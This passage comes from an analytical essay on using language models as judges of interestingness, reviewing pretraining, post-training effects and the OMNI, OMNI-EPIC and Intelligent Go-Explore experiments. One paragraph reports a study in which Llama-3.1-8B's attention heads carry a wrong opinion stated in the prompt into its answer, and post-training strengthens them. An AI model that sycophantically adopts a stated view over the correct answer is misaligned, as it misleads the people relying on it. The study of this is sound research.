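0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

on average. Knowing what people find surprising has saved 0.71 bits. That is very little, but there are a great many sentences that start with "oddly enough", "what nobody expected" or "as usual", and each of them rewards the same knowledge.

A model couldn't get this improvement in prediction by memorising a list of surprising things. If the sentence had begun "As you would expect", the probabilities of the crust and the label would swap. If the loaf had been out for ten minutes, the hard crust would be the surprising part. To do well on all these versions, a model needs something like an estimate of what a reader expects, given the bread and the time that has passed. Representing that once and reusing it takes less capacity than learning every case separately. Similarly, predicting what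 follows phrases such as "what matters here is" requires knowledge of what is important. This is the strongest reason to believe the second premise, though it shows only that training rewards a general representation, and a particular model may use something cruder.

A great deal of text about interest does reward something cruder. Museum brochures call their collections fascinating, and press releases call results exciting. The model's task is to predict the brochure's verdict, so in a brochure it should predict "fascinating" whatever is in the cases. Pretraining teaches the model something like

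P(verdict | x, c)

where x is the item and c is the surrounding text, which gives away roughly who is judging and what they are trying to do. A model that has learned this well can imitate the taste of a bored teenager, a grant reviewer or an advertiser, and nothing in the training favours one of them over the others.

A person who judges by a standard gives an item the same verdict regardless of who asks or what others have said about it. A model that imitates verdicts need not be as consistent, because what others have said helps predict how the text will continue. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) shows this influence inside a network answering factual questions. The researchers put a wrong answer into the prompt as a bare statement of fact. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, they identified one group of attention heads (components that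 move information from one position in the text to another) that carried the stated opinion towards the answer, and another that retrieved the right answer.

The heads that carry the opinion were already present in the base model, which has been through pretraining only. Post-training made them stronger and left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged. The ten strongest heads had more than twice the effect in the post-trained model (0.116 against 0.051), but picking them after the fact exaggerates the change. Across the whole group, the effect grew by closer to a third. If the same thing happens with interest, which has no right answer to counter the opinion, then the wording of a prompt that introduces a task as "a promising new idea" will partly determine the model's verdict.

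Imitation may still be good enough for a search. If a developer uses the same prompt for every candidate, c stays fixed and the verdict depends only on the candidate and the archive, as it would with a standard. The prompt then determines the taste. In their Crafter experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the model worked examples of choosing interesting tasks, so it had to match a taste they had partly shown it. Their later prompt for the simulated kitchen had no such examples and relied more on what the model had already learned. Verdicts become less reliable when another model writes the candidates' descriptions, because their tone can vary from flat to breathless and change c each time.

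### What post-training keeps

The third premise matters in practice because developers don't release the base versions of frontier models, so almost anyone who builds a judge from one has to use a post-trained version. Researchers can compare base and post-trained versions only for smaller, open models, and several groups have done so since 2025.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested base and post-trained versions of three open models on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey. In one method, which they call emulation, the model answers repeatedly as a single person in an interview, and the researchers compare the spread of its answers with the spread among real people. In the other, estimation, they ask the model what share of people would choose each option.

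The base models were better at emulation in every comparison. On an error measure that penalizes distant misses on the answer scale more than near ones, they scored between 0.42 and 0.46, while their post-trained versions scored between 0.57 and 0.70. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have scored 0.58. The post-trained models largely repeated the same answer, and raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, didn't fix this. The post-trained models were mostly better at estimation. The largest had an error of 0.35, against 0.46 for its base version, while the smallest pair had almost the same error. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic offers only in post-trained form, had the lowest error, at 0.27.

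Two of the three base models also beat the even spread at estimation, so Grief-Albert and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how opinions are distributed is present before post-training. This fits the first half of the premise, that post-training keeps what pretraining supplied. The results also show that how a developer phrases the question can matter more than which model she uses. Someone who wants to know how many people would enjoy a task should ask a post-trained model for the number. If she instead asks for its own opinion twenty times and counts the answers, she will mostly get the same opinion and will miss items that half the audience loves and the other half hates.

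Other comparisons also found more variety in base models, though with cruder measures. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 200 questions ten times each and grouped the answers by shared word pairs. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average and the post-trained model's into 3.6. For more than a quarter of the questions, the post-trained model gave essentially one answer. Some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The method also counts different wordings of the same answer as variety. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) used open-ended requests and found that the base version of Llama-3-8B gave more varied but lower-quality answers than the post-trained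 version.

The largest study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), looked at behaviour rather than opinions. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decided whether a string of letters was an English word. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did. In nearly every pair, the post-trained model predicted people worse than its base version. This was not only because people behave more randomly than post-trained models, since the post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people's choices less well.

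The differences are small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. But across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.04, then 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. If the trend carries over to judgements of interest, newer judges will increasingly reflect their post-training.

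None of these studies measured interest, and there seems to be no published comparison of a base model with its post-trained version at predicting how interesting people find things. Economic opinions are a poor substitute because they follow party lines, which the models may have learned. A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. A researcher would take a set of problems or ideas that people have already rated, have both versions of a model estimate the average rating and also answer as individual raters, and compare the errors. The result would matter most for reasoning models, whose judgments of interest seem to depend on difficulty.

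There is some reason to expect post-training to favour the familiar. In this stage, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers as human raters would. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models and found that most gave higher scores to more common English words, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. The researchers compare this to the way people come to like what they see often. Part of the effect arose because pleasant words are also common. After allowing for this, the researchers found the effect in only 2 of the 10 models when the prompt asked for the best thing, but in 8 when it asked for the worst. Single words are very different from research ideas, and nobody has shown that this preference makes a finished model rate common ideas as more interesting.

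A weakness of all these comparisons is that they treat the base model as a sample of human writing. For recent base models such as Llama or Mistral, nobody outside the developers can rule out that the training data included other models' output, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out. A growing share of the web also comes from models. Some of what looks like the effect of pretraining on human text may therefore come from other models' post-training, picked up through their output.

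### Whose interest the text records

Even if a model has learned from human text what interests people and has retained it, much more of that text comes from some people than from others. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre, since sports pages mostly report sport, and tabloids and financial papers exaggerate different things. A model trained on all of these genres learns a mixture of interests, weighted by how much each group writes and how much of its writing the developers collected.

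Language and region affect the mixture. *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models* (2024) notes that much of the training text comes from the Western world, and suggests this as a possible cause of odd results in tests for racial bias. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work in which people from different cultures, given the same instructions, described different features of the same picture. Collecting text in more languages would help with that kind of gap, but not with what people everywhere leave out. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, adding translated captions did not improve performance on counting or spatial position.

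*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on facts that appear rarely in training text, including specialist knowledge, languages with little written material online and poorly digitised history. Models learn rare facts disproportionately badly, and when they lack one they often produce a fluent false statement instead of expressing uncertainty. A model judging interestingness could therefore confidently call routine work in a small field original. It could also miss what specialists find interesting. On Davis's account, they are interested when a claim denies an assumption they share, and the shared assumptions of a field with two hundred members appear in very little online text.

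What people find interesting also changes over time. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a Pew survey from 2019, but their models were trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025, and the researchers can't tell whether the models reproduce the opinions of one period or a blend of several. If they blend periods, their judgments of research would include hindsight. A model trained today has decades of discussion of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen in its training data and would surely call it interesting. A model trained only on the physics journals of 1950 might well have overlooked it, as most physicists did.

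Post-training then changes whose views a model's answers reflect. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tracked OLMo-2, whose developers publish every stage of its training, from the base model through three rounds of post-training. The model's answers moved closer to those in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and further from those in two other surveys. The researchers suspect that the post-training data happened to resemble some populations more than others. The direction of the change also depends on the developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that the post-trained versions of Llama and Qwen were more willing than their base versions to let personal preference override a cultural norm, and linked this to what the two developers say they trained for.

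A prompt can ask a model for the judgement of a particular population, such as chemists or retired teachers. This works to some extent for broad groups, at least on political and economic questions. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiment, base and post-trained models both produced differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, but the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Prompting barely works for individuals. Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, and this hardly changed how well they predicted that participant's responses.

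Training on people's choices worked better. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of experiments. On tasks it had never seen, Centaur predicted people better than its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations, a gain twice the size of the average loss from reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues propose tuning the judge on human ratings, which would apply the same approach to interest. The ratings would then have to come from the people whose interest the search is supposed to follow.

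## What OMNI and its successors tested

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in 2023 in three simulated environments, with GPT-3 and GPT-4 as the judges. It probably matters little that both models are now several generations old. GPT-3 already did about as well as a judge the researchers had written by hand for the same environment, so a newer model had almost no room to do better. The experiments are limited mostly by what they counted as interesting.

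### How OMNI picks a task

The agent learns by reinforcement learning: it tries a task, gets a reward if it succeeds, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. To work out learning progress, the program first adjusts the agent's success rate s on each task for the rate r that random actions would achieve:

s′ = (s − r) / (1 − r)

An agent that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. The program then updates its two running averages, with the slow one trailing behind the fast one:

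fast ← 0.1 × s′ + 0.9 × fast

slow ← 0.1 × fast + 0.9 × slow

It passes both averages through a reweighting function f, and the learning progress is the gap between the results:

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

learning progress = |f(fast) − f(slow)|

The function turns 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.69, but 0.8 into 0.97 and 0.9 into 0.99. An improvement from 10% to 20% therefore counts about thirteen times as much as one from 80% to 90%.

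Only now does the program use the language model. It sorts the tasks into interesting and boring with a loop:

1. Among the tasks not yet sorted, the program takes the one with the highest success rate and puts it in the interesting set.
2. It prompts the model with the interesting set, described as tasks the agent already does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting.
3. It moves the tasks that the model calls boring into the boring set and goes back to step 1, until no tasks are left.

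Suppose the agent in Crafter is best at collecting wood. That task enters the interesting set, and the model then rejects collecting two pieces, three pieces and so on up to ten. The next task to enter might be placing a table. The model can only reject tasks, not propose them, and any task it doesn't reject is counted as interesting when its turn comes. The order of the loop also helps, because collecting one piece of wood is easier than collecting two and so nearly always comes up first. The model then only has to recognise the others as repeats.

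Finally, the program multiplies the learning progress of every boring task by 0.001, then rescales the values for all tasks so that they add up to 1. It uses these values as the probabilities for drawing the next task. The table shows the effect on five tasks with invented success rates.

| Task | Slow average | Fast average | Learning progress | Verdict | Share of practice without the judge | Share with the judge |
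|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.015 | Interesting | 3% | 8% |
| Collect 2 wood | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.106 | Boring | 22% | 0.05% |
| Collect 3 wood | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.192 | Boring | 39% | 0.1% |
| Place table | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.179 | Interesting | 36% | 92% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 0 | Interesting | 0% | 0% |

Without the judge, the agent would spend about 61% of its practice collecting second and third pieces of wood. With the judge, it would attempt those tasks about once in 650 tries and spend most of its time on the table task. The iron pickaxe would get no practice either way, because the agent isn't yet improving at it. The full method also standardises the learning-progress scores and passes them through an S-shaped function before applying the factor of 0.001. This changes the shares, but the boring tasks still lose nearly all of their practice.

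### The main results

Zhang and colleagues kept the 15 of Crafter's 22 tasks that are unrelated to survival and labeled them interesting. They added the 90 numerical repeats as boring tasks and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, which they assumed the agent would always fail. These last tasks were meant to distract methods that ignore difficulty, and an agent that drew tasks at random spent about nine tenths of its attempts on them.

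BabyAI is a small grid world of four rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent can be given four types of instruction: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. A task is a sequence of one to five instructions, which gives 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks. GPT-4 judged which tasks were interesting.

The third environment, AI2-THOR, is a nearly photorealistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. Here GPT-4 invented the tasks as well as judging them. It received lists of the tasks the agent could and couldn't do, proposed three new ones at a time, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

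The researchers ran each method ten times, for 100 million steps in the two games and 1 million in the kitchen. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the games, or 60% in the kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
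| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 (2–3) | 9 (9–11) | 14 (14–14) |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks together | 4 (4–6) | 55 (54–56) | 82 (80–87) |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 (0–1) | 4 (4–6) | 8 (7–10) |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 (0–2) | 2 (0–3) | 13 (11–17) |

OMNI beat learning progress alone in all three environments, at each of the four points in training where the researchers compared them (p < 0.001). In Crafter, its average success rate on the interesting tasks was 78%, against 52% for learning progress and 10% for random choice. The result also held in a smaller experiment that restored the survival part of the game, though with only three runs per method. In BabyAI, the gain was small in absolute terms, since the agent learned 8 of 1,364 tasks.

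The second row of the table is the most informative. OMNI's agent hardly ever practised the boring tasks directly, yet it learned about 68 of them, while the agent that practised them freely learned about 46. Learning to make tools requires gathering plenty of wood, so OMNI's agent evidently practised the boring tasks in the course of learning others. This supports classifying them as redundant.

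### The hand-written judge

To test the model's judgments of interestingness, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with an "oracle", a handwritten rule that gives interesting tasks a weight of 1 and all others 0.001. In Crafter, the rule counts the 15 original tasks as interesting. In BabyAI, it counts single-instruction tasks as interesting, because the other tasks are built from them and the agents had not finished learning even the single-instruction tasks.

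OMNI and the oracle nearly tied in the two games, where all but one of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. With ten runs per method, this doesn't prove that they are equal, but they also produced similar patterns of practice and success task by task. The OMNI paper concludes that foundation models can capture key aspects of what humans typically find interesting.

The tie may also be less impressive than it sounds, because the oracle's choice among the learnable tasks is easy to reproduce. In Crafter, a programmer could do it by skipping every task with a number in its name, and in BabyAI by skipping every task that contains the word "then". The model therefore tied with about one line of code in each game. Someone had to understand the game to write that line, and the researchers point out that writing an oracle won't always be possible in more complex domains.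 But the results from these two games can't show that the model would succeed where such a rule is hard to write.

### Compound and synonymous tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran two variants of the Crafter experiment to check that the judge could recognise other kinds of boring task. Both used 30 million steps instead of 100 million.

In one variant, the researchers added all 105 pairs of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and counted these compounds as boring. OMNI learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks (11–11), the same as the oracle, while learning progress alone reached 9 (8–9). Counting boring tasks too, OMNI learned 96 (93–99), the oracle 101 (97–105) and learning progress 67 (65–69). The oracle was now significantly better than OMNI at some points in training, so the model's judgments had become slightly worse. The published Crafter prompt has no compounds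 in its worked examples, so if the researchers reused it here, the model had to generalize slightly beyond those examples.

In the other variant, the researchers wrote each task in six ways, so the agent might face "collect wood", "gather wood" and "harvest wood", which all have the same condition for success. GPT-3 classified the synonyms as boring. OMNI still learned more of the interesting tasks than learning progress did, but the two methods learned about the same number of tasks overall, 307 (296–318) and 302 (287–306). The oracle learned 389 (380–393).

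The oracle did better because it counted the synonyms as interesting. The agent had no prior knowledge of language and received each task as a bag of words, which records only which words occur. "Gather wood" therefore looked as different from "collect wood" as any other task did, and the agent had to learn its meaning separately. When the researchers added a sentence or two to the prompt explaining that the agent lacked a sense of language, GPT-3 classified the synonyms differently, and OMNI learned 393 tasks (376–397), matching the oracle.

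Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the first verdict as a wrong assumption about the agent, but most people would have given the same answer. Someone who can already collect wood would find it pointless to be taught to gather it. So in this experiment the ordinary human idea of what counts as a repeat was worse for the search than one fitted to the agent, and the researchers only noticed because they had an oracle to compare with. Lenat corrected AM in much the same way, by adding rules after watching it fail. Without an oracle, somebody would have to spot such a mistake from the agent's progress alone.

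The researchers did test whether the model could do that job itself. When they gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the agent's success rates on the synonymous tasks, both models plausibly explained the differences and changed their verdicts without being told what was wrong. The researchers present this finding as preliminary and did not train agents with this method.

### What the prompts taught

The model was supposed to bring its sense of interest from pretraining, but the prompts for the two games supplied much of it anyway.

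The Crafter prompt contains three worked examples. In one, the agent does well at collecting wood, and the correct answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as False, meaning boring, and everything else as True. The other two follow the same pattern with iron pickaxes and with placing stones. Every answer fits a simple rule that ignores the number and rejects a task if its verb and object match one already learned. A model could follow this pattern without any idea of what bores people. The prompt also gives the aim as learning "as many different skills as possible", so it more or less equates interesting with different.

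The BabyAI prompt explicitly defines interesting tasks as, roughly, those that are sufficiently different from what the agent can do, novel, diverse and worth learning. Its three examples explain that recombinations of learned tasks "are not interesting" and that a task is interesting if it contains a new action, such as picking something up. A short program could check for new actions by comparing lists. There are only four actions, so once the interesting set includes all four, every other task is a recombination, which is almost exactly what the oracle assumes.

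The results are still not trivial, because GPT-3 had to generalise from three examples to tasks it had not seen labelled, and writing a few examples takes less work than designing a new formula for each environment. But success on these prompts is evidence that language models can learn a rule from examples, and much weaker evidence that pretraining had already given them a sense of what people find interesting.

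The kitchen prompt is a better test of the premise because it has the same loose definition of interesting as the BabyAI prompt but no worked examples, which the researchers found unnecessary. The comparison has a different problem, however, because most of the baselines' tasks were too difficult, as the researchers acknowledge. A program created these tasks by combining up to ten random states of the kitchen and removing those that could never occur, such as a fridge in the agent's hand. GPT-4 then put the result into words. One sample task involved breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing some bread, which an agent that has just learned to find a potato will not manage.

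GPT-4's proposals for OMNI differed from these random tasks in at least three ways. They were sensible things to do in a kitchen, they suited the agent's current ability because the prompt asked for that, and they were supposed to be interesting. Any one of these differences could have produced much of the gap between 13 tasks and 2. The researchers could also test agents only on tasks that had come up during training, so a method that set easier tasks was tested on easier tasks. To isolate the effect of interestingness, they would have needed another run in which GPT-4 proposed sensible, learnable tasks without being asked for interesting ones.

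The researchers print only one sample of GPT-4's output. In it, the agent could already bring an apple, a knife and a potato into view, and GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. The first two are new kinds of task. Finding the coffee machine repeats the earlier task with a different object, so it should count as boring by the standard of the silverware example. It may still have been good advice for a beginner, since the agent had so far failed to find the bread or a plate. One sample can't show how often GPT-4 made such suggestions.

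### The similarity filter

The obvious control for all these experiments is a filter that rejects a task if it resembles one the agent has already learned, without using a language model to judge it. Zhang and colleagues ran one version of this control, though only in Crafter. They turned each task description into a list of numbers with a sentence-embedding model, which is trained to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. They then grouped the tasks with a standard clustering algorithm and classified a task as boring if it fell into the same cluster as one already in the interesting set. They left the rest of OMNI unchanged.

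When the only boring tasks were repeats, this filter did not differ significantly from GPT-3, and the two led to similar patterns of practice. So on the main Crafter task, the language model's judgement gave no detectable benefit over a measure of similarity.

Once the researchers added compound tasks, GPT-3 did significantly better than the embedding model. They suggest that the embedding model overrates tasks with longer descriptions. "Collect coal" is grammatically close to "collect wood", while "collect wood and stone" is longer and more unusual, so the filter treats the compound as the newer task. A language model can work out that an agent able to collect wood and stone separately gains little from doing both. This is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-3 does something a crude measure of distance can't. But its advantage was in recognising repeats, and a rule against any task containing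 "and" would have caught the same ones.

The embedding model was also trained on human text, so this control compares two uses of pretraining. None of the three environments has the simplest control, a rule that uses only the words of the task, and BabyAI and the kitchen have no similarity filter at all.

Of the four meanings of "interesting", OMNI's experiments mainly tested non-redundancy. They did not test stated interest, because no people rated the tasks, or what people choose to work on. They tested fruitfulness in a limited way, since practising the interesting tasks made the agent better at nearly everything else later. But the researchers had chosen the 15 interesting tasks before GPT-3 judged anything, so the experiments show that their choice was useful to the agent and that GPT-3 could reproduce it.

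### OMNI-EPIC and its two judges

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) went further than the kitchen experiment by having language models write the environment as well as the task. Two of OMNI's creators, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, were on the team. The agent is a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 that can drive, turn and jump, and it trains in worlds written as Python programs for a physics simulator.

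The archive holds the description and code of every task the robot has learned or failed to learn, beginning with three that the researchers wrote. To create a new task, the program picks one at random from the archive and retrieves the five learned and five failed tasks that are most similar to it. It measures similarity by the angle between their embeddings a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

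Claude 3 Opus, the first judge, reads these ten tasks and proposes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting. It then writes the code, with up to five attempts to fix errors. The second judge, GPT-4o, compares the finished task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the program discards it. Otherwise, a robot trains on the task for two million steps, usually about an hour, starting from the skills of a robot that has solved a similar task.

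The researchers added the second judge because the first sees only a small part of the archive, and because they expected a model to be better at evaluating an idea than at producing a good one. They compare this to a scientist who reads a few papers, has an idea, and then checks the literature to see whether anyone has published it.

The second judge's prompt gives five reasons for calling a task interesting, and any one of them is enough. The task may be novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy for the robot, or useful according to humans. These reasons mix several senses of "interesting". A task that is fun to watch is interesting in the stated sense, while a novel one is only non-redundant. A "yes" doesn't show which reason applied, and with five alternatives the test is easy to pass.

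The second judge, GPT-4o, rejected very little. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected one. The first judge may have been so good that little remained to reject, or the second may have been too lenient or judged tasks much as the first did. The paper has no independent measure of interestingness that could distinguish these explanations.

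The researchers ran the control that the kitchen experiment lacked. In one version of the system, they removed the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skipped the second judge, but kept the request for learnable tasks. In another, they removed the archive. They compared both versions with the full system in two ways.

To compare variety, the researchers ran each version of the system for 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming that a robot would succeed at every task. They reduced the embedding of each task to two numbers, laid a 50-by-50 grid over the resulting map, and counted the squares that contained at least one task. The full system filled more squares than either of the reduced versions, a difference they report as significant at p < 0.05. But they had only three runs per version, and an exact form of their test can't give a value below 0.05 with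 so few runs, so their figure must rest on an approximation or on several measurements per run. In the shorter runs with real training, the differences in variety were not always significant.

The other comparison counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard and that a robot eventually solved. A stricter count, new in this paper, included only those that a foundation model also classified as interesting compared with tasks already solved. The full system did significantly better on both counts over five runs. The plain count is more convincing, because the stricter one is partly circular: it relies on the same kind of model judgments whose usefulness is being tested. The two counts were identical for the full system, since the model classified every learned task as interesting.

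So asking a language model for interesting tasks makes its proposals more varied and yields more solvable tasks. This goes beyond OMNI's own experiments. But the researchers removed both judges at once, so their data can't show which one mattered. The squares on the map also measure distance between descriptions, which is non-redundancy again, so a model that merely follows an instruction to be different would score well.

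In one of two smaller experiments, Faldor and colleagues removed the request for learnable tasks from the prompt and asked only for interesting and novel ones. The robot learned none of the tasks. This was a single run, and the prompt also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which are hard to learn in. Still, the result fits the idea that choosing interesting tasks helps little if the search ignores what the agent can do. In the other experiment, robots that started with skills learned on earlier tasks solved a median of 63% of new tasks (42–70), while robots that trained from scratch solved 37% (32–54). The earlier tasks therefore served as stepping stones. The experiment didn't compare interesting tasks with dull ones, so it can't show that the judges picked better stepping stones than chance would have.

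The system could also be recreating environments from its training data. The researchers searched online for copies and found none, but they say they can't rule this out. In a long search, the whole premise depends on whether the judge can generalise beyond human data once its archive is full of new discoveries. The researchers hope it could, but they leave the question for later work.

### Choosing which state to return to

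*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) applied a language model's judgments of what is interesting to Go-Explore, an older method for environments where an agent must take many correct steps before it gets any reward. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, picks one, returns to it, and explores from there with random actions. It did very well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that earlier methods had failed at, but its designers had to write rules for that game, such as treating a state as new if the player had reached a new place or held more keys.

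Lu and colleagues replaced the rules with GPT-4, which picks the most promising state to return to, chooses the actions to try there, and decides whether to archive each new state. The prompt defines a promising state as one likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states. The test for archiving a state is whether it is relevant to the task or "could lead to further stepping stones". Of the prompts described so far, this one comes closest to having the model judge fruitfulness.

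The researchers tested the system on the Game of 24, text versions of BabyAI tasks, and text adventure games. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In one of the adventure games, the player finds ingredients and cooks a meal. The researchers then removed the model's judgement from the system one part at a time. The table shows the percentage solved, with approximate 95% intervals, for 100 problems in the Game of 24 and 25 runs in each of the others. The BabyAI task in the table is to put one object next to another.

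| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 ± 14 | 92 ± 10 |
| Random choice of state | 96 ± 3.5 | 48 ± 20 | 76 ± 16 |
| Archive keeps every state | 93 ± 5 | 64 ± 20 | 64 ± 20 |
| Random actions | 68 ± 9 | 24 ± 16 | 0 |
| All three changes together | 61 ± 9.5 | 4 ± 6 | 0 |
| Hand-written Go-Explore | 38 ± 22 | 4 ± 6 | 0 |

Choosing good actions matters most, but it depends more on competence than on a sense of what is interesting. A player can know that 6 times 4 is 24 without finding the numbers interesting. Judging states is closer to the model's task in OMNI, and its benefits are smaller and less certain. Letting the model pick the state clearly helped in BabyAI. In the cooking game its advantage over random choice was within the margin of error, and in the Game of 24, where a solution takes only three steps, there was little to gain. Filtering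 the archive helped in all three games, though the intervals overlap in BabyAI and the cooking game. It also kept the archive small. Without filtering, the BabyAI archive grew to about eight times the size.

The full system beat the hand-written rules by a wide margin, but the comparison isn't a fair test of GPT-4's judgement of states. Go-Explore, as run here, returned most often to the states it had visited least, then acted at random. Both the hand-written and the fully random versions failed in the two longer games, probably because 250 steps are too few for random actions to make progress. The original Go-Explore used millions or even billions of steps. The paper lacks a version in which GPT-4 chooses the actions while a simple rule, such as returning to the least-visited state, determines where to start. If that version had matched the full system, GPT-4's judgement of states would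 have added nothing to a count of visits.

In Coin Collector, a game where the player searches a maze of rooms for a coin, the full system was the only method the researchers tried that succeeded. They noticed that GPT-4 picked rooms with unexplored exits and dropped rooms whose exits it had tried. This is close to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores everything nearby before going further. It is impressive that GPT-4 did this without being told to, but breadth-first search would probably have solved the maze too.

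These problems also have a goal. A state in the cooking game is promising if it brings the player closer to the meal, and the researchers can check at the end whether it did. An open-ended search has no set goal, so the model has to judge what a state might lead to without knowing what would count as success. Lu and colleagues' results show that GPT-4 could judge promise reasonably well over dozens of steps in small worlds with familiar rules. They give much less reason to expect the same over years of research.

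### The missing comparison with people

Clune is an author of all three papers, and most of the work comes from his laboratory at the University of British Columbia. That is normal for a new idea, but it means the same few people have mostly decided what the judge should count as interesting and how to score it.

The only study of human judgement in the three papers' main experiments is in *OMNI-EPIC*, and it concerns task success. Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of robots attempting tasks, along with the task descriptions, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The participants agreed with the program's verdict 72.7% of the time, so there is some noise in the counts of solved tasks.

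The participants were already watching the videos and reading the descriptions. If the researchers had also asked them how interesting each task was, and had included some tasks that GPT-4o rejected and some from the version without judges, they could have compared the model's judgments with those of 50 people. At 25 cents per answer, the extra question would have cost very little.

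## Whether models agree with what people say interests them

Other researchers have collected human ratings, which the OMNI experiments lack, though for contest mathematics, research proposals, board games and photographs instead of robot tasks. People and models judged the same items, so these studies directly compare models' judgments with what people say interests them. They are also a cleaner test than OMNI's games, because the prompts contained no worked examples and mostly let each judge decide what "interesting" means. All the models had been through post-training, so the results show what a developer can get out of a finished model and are only indirect evidence of what models learn in pretraining.

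### Mathematics problems

The most detailed comparison is by Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked people to take part only if they found math problems interesting.

The researchers took eight problems from American school contests and wrote a variant of each by changing the numbers, adding or removing a step, or making the wording ambiguous. In one problem, a boy counts backward by 7s from 100, and the solver has to find his 10th number in the original and his 5th in the variant. The researchers added two control problems, a hard system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", and excluded any participant who rated the sum above 90 out of 100 for interest.

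Each participant saw both controls and one version of each of the other problems, thought about each problem for at least a minute, and rated how interesting and difficult it was from 0 to 100. The researchers gave 12 language models nearly the same instructions and collected 20 ratings of every problem from each model.

They then averaged the ratings of each problem, which gives a list h of 18 human averages and a list m of 18 averages for each model. They measured agreement by R², the squared correlation between the lists:

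R² = cov(h, m)² / (var(h) × var(m))

R² is 1 if the two sets of averages, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rated every problem exactly 30 points higher than people did would still score 1.

The models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78. The three Mistral models matched people's interest best, but were mostly poor at matching their difficulty ratings. Reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did badly on both.

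These scores probably overstate the models' agreement with people a little. Nearly everyone finds 28 + 13 dull, and one extreme item like that raises R² for any sensible rater. A search needs its judge mostly to choose between tasks that all look reasonable.

### The noise ceiling

An average over about 30 people depends on which 30 took part. To measure how much, Mishra and colleagues repeatedly split the participants at random into two halves and computed R² between the halves' averages, which came to 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87). They use this as the noise ceiling, a benchmark for how closely a model can be expected to match people.

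The best model scored above the ceiling, which sounds impossible. But the ceiling compares one noisy half with another noisy half, whereas the model's score compares it with the average of everybody, which is less noisy. A standard result from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how much this matters. If the ratings of two single people correlate at r₁, then the averages of two groups of n people correlate at

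rₙ = n r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) r₁)

An R² of 0.72 between the halves means a correlation of about 0.85 between groups of 15. With groups of 30, the correlation would rise to about 0.92. This is also the highest R² we would expect from a perfect predictor of people's average when tested against the full group. The best model reached 0.78.

By the same formula, a correlation of 0.85 between groups of 15 implies a correlation of about 0.27 between individuals. One more participant would then predict the group's average with an R² of about 0.25, the average of three participants with about 0.49, and the average of 15 with about 0.78. The worst model therefore predicted the group's average about as well as the average of three people would have, and the best about as well as the average of 15.

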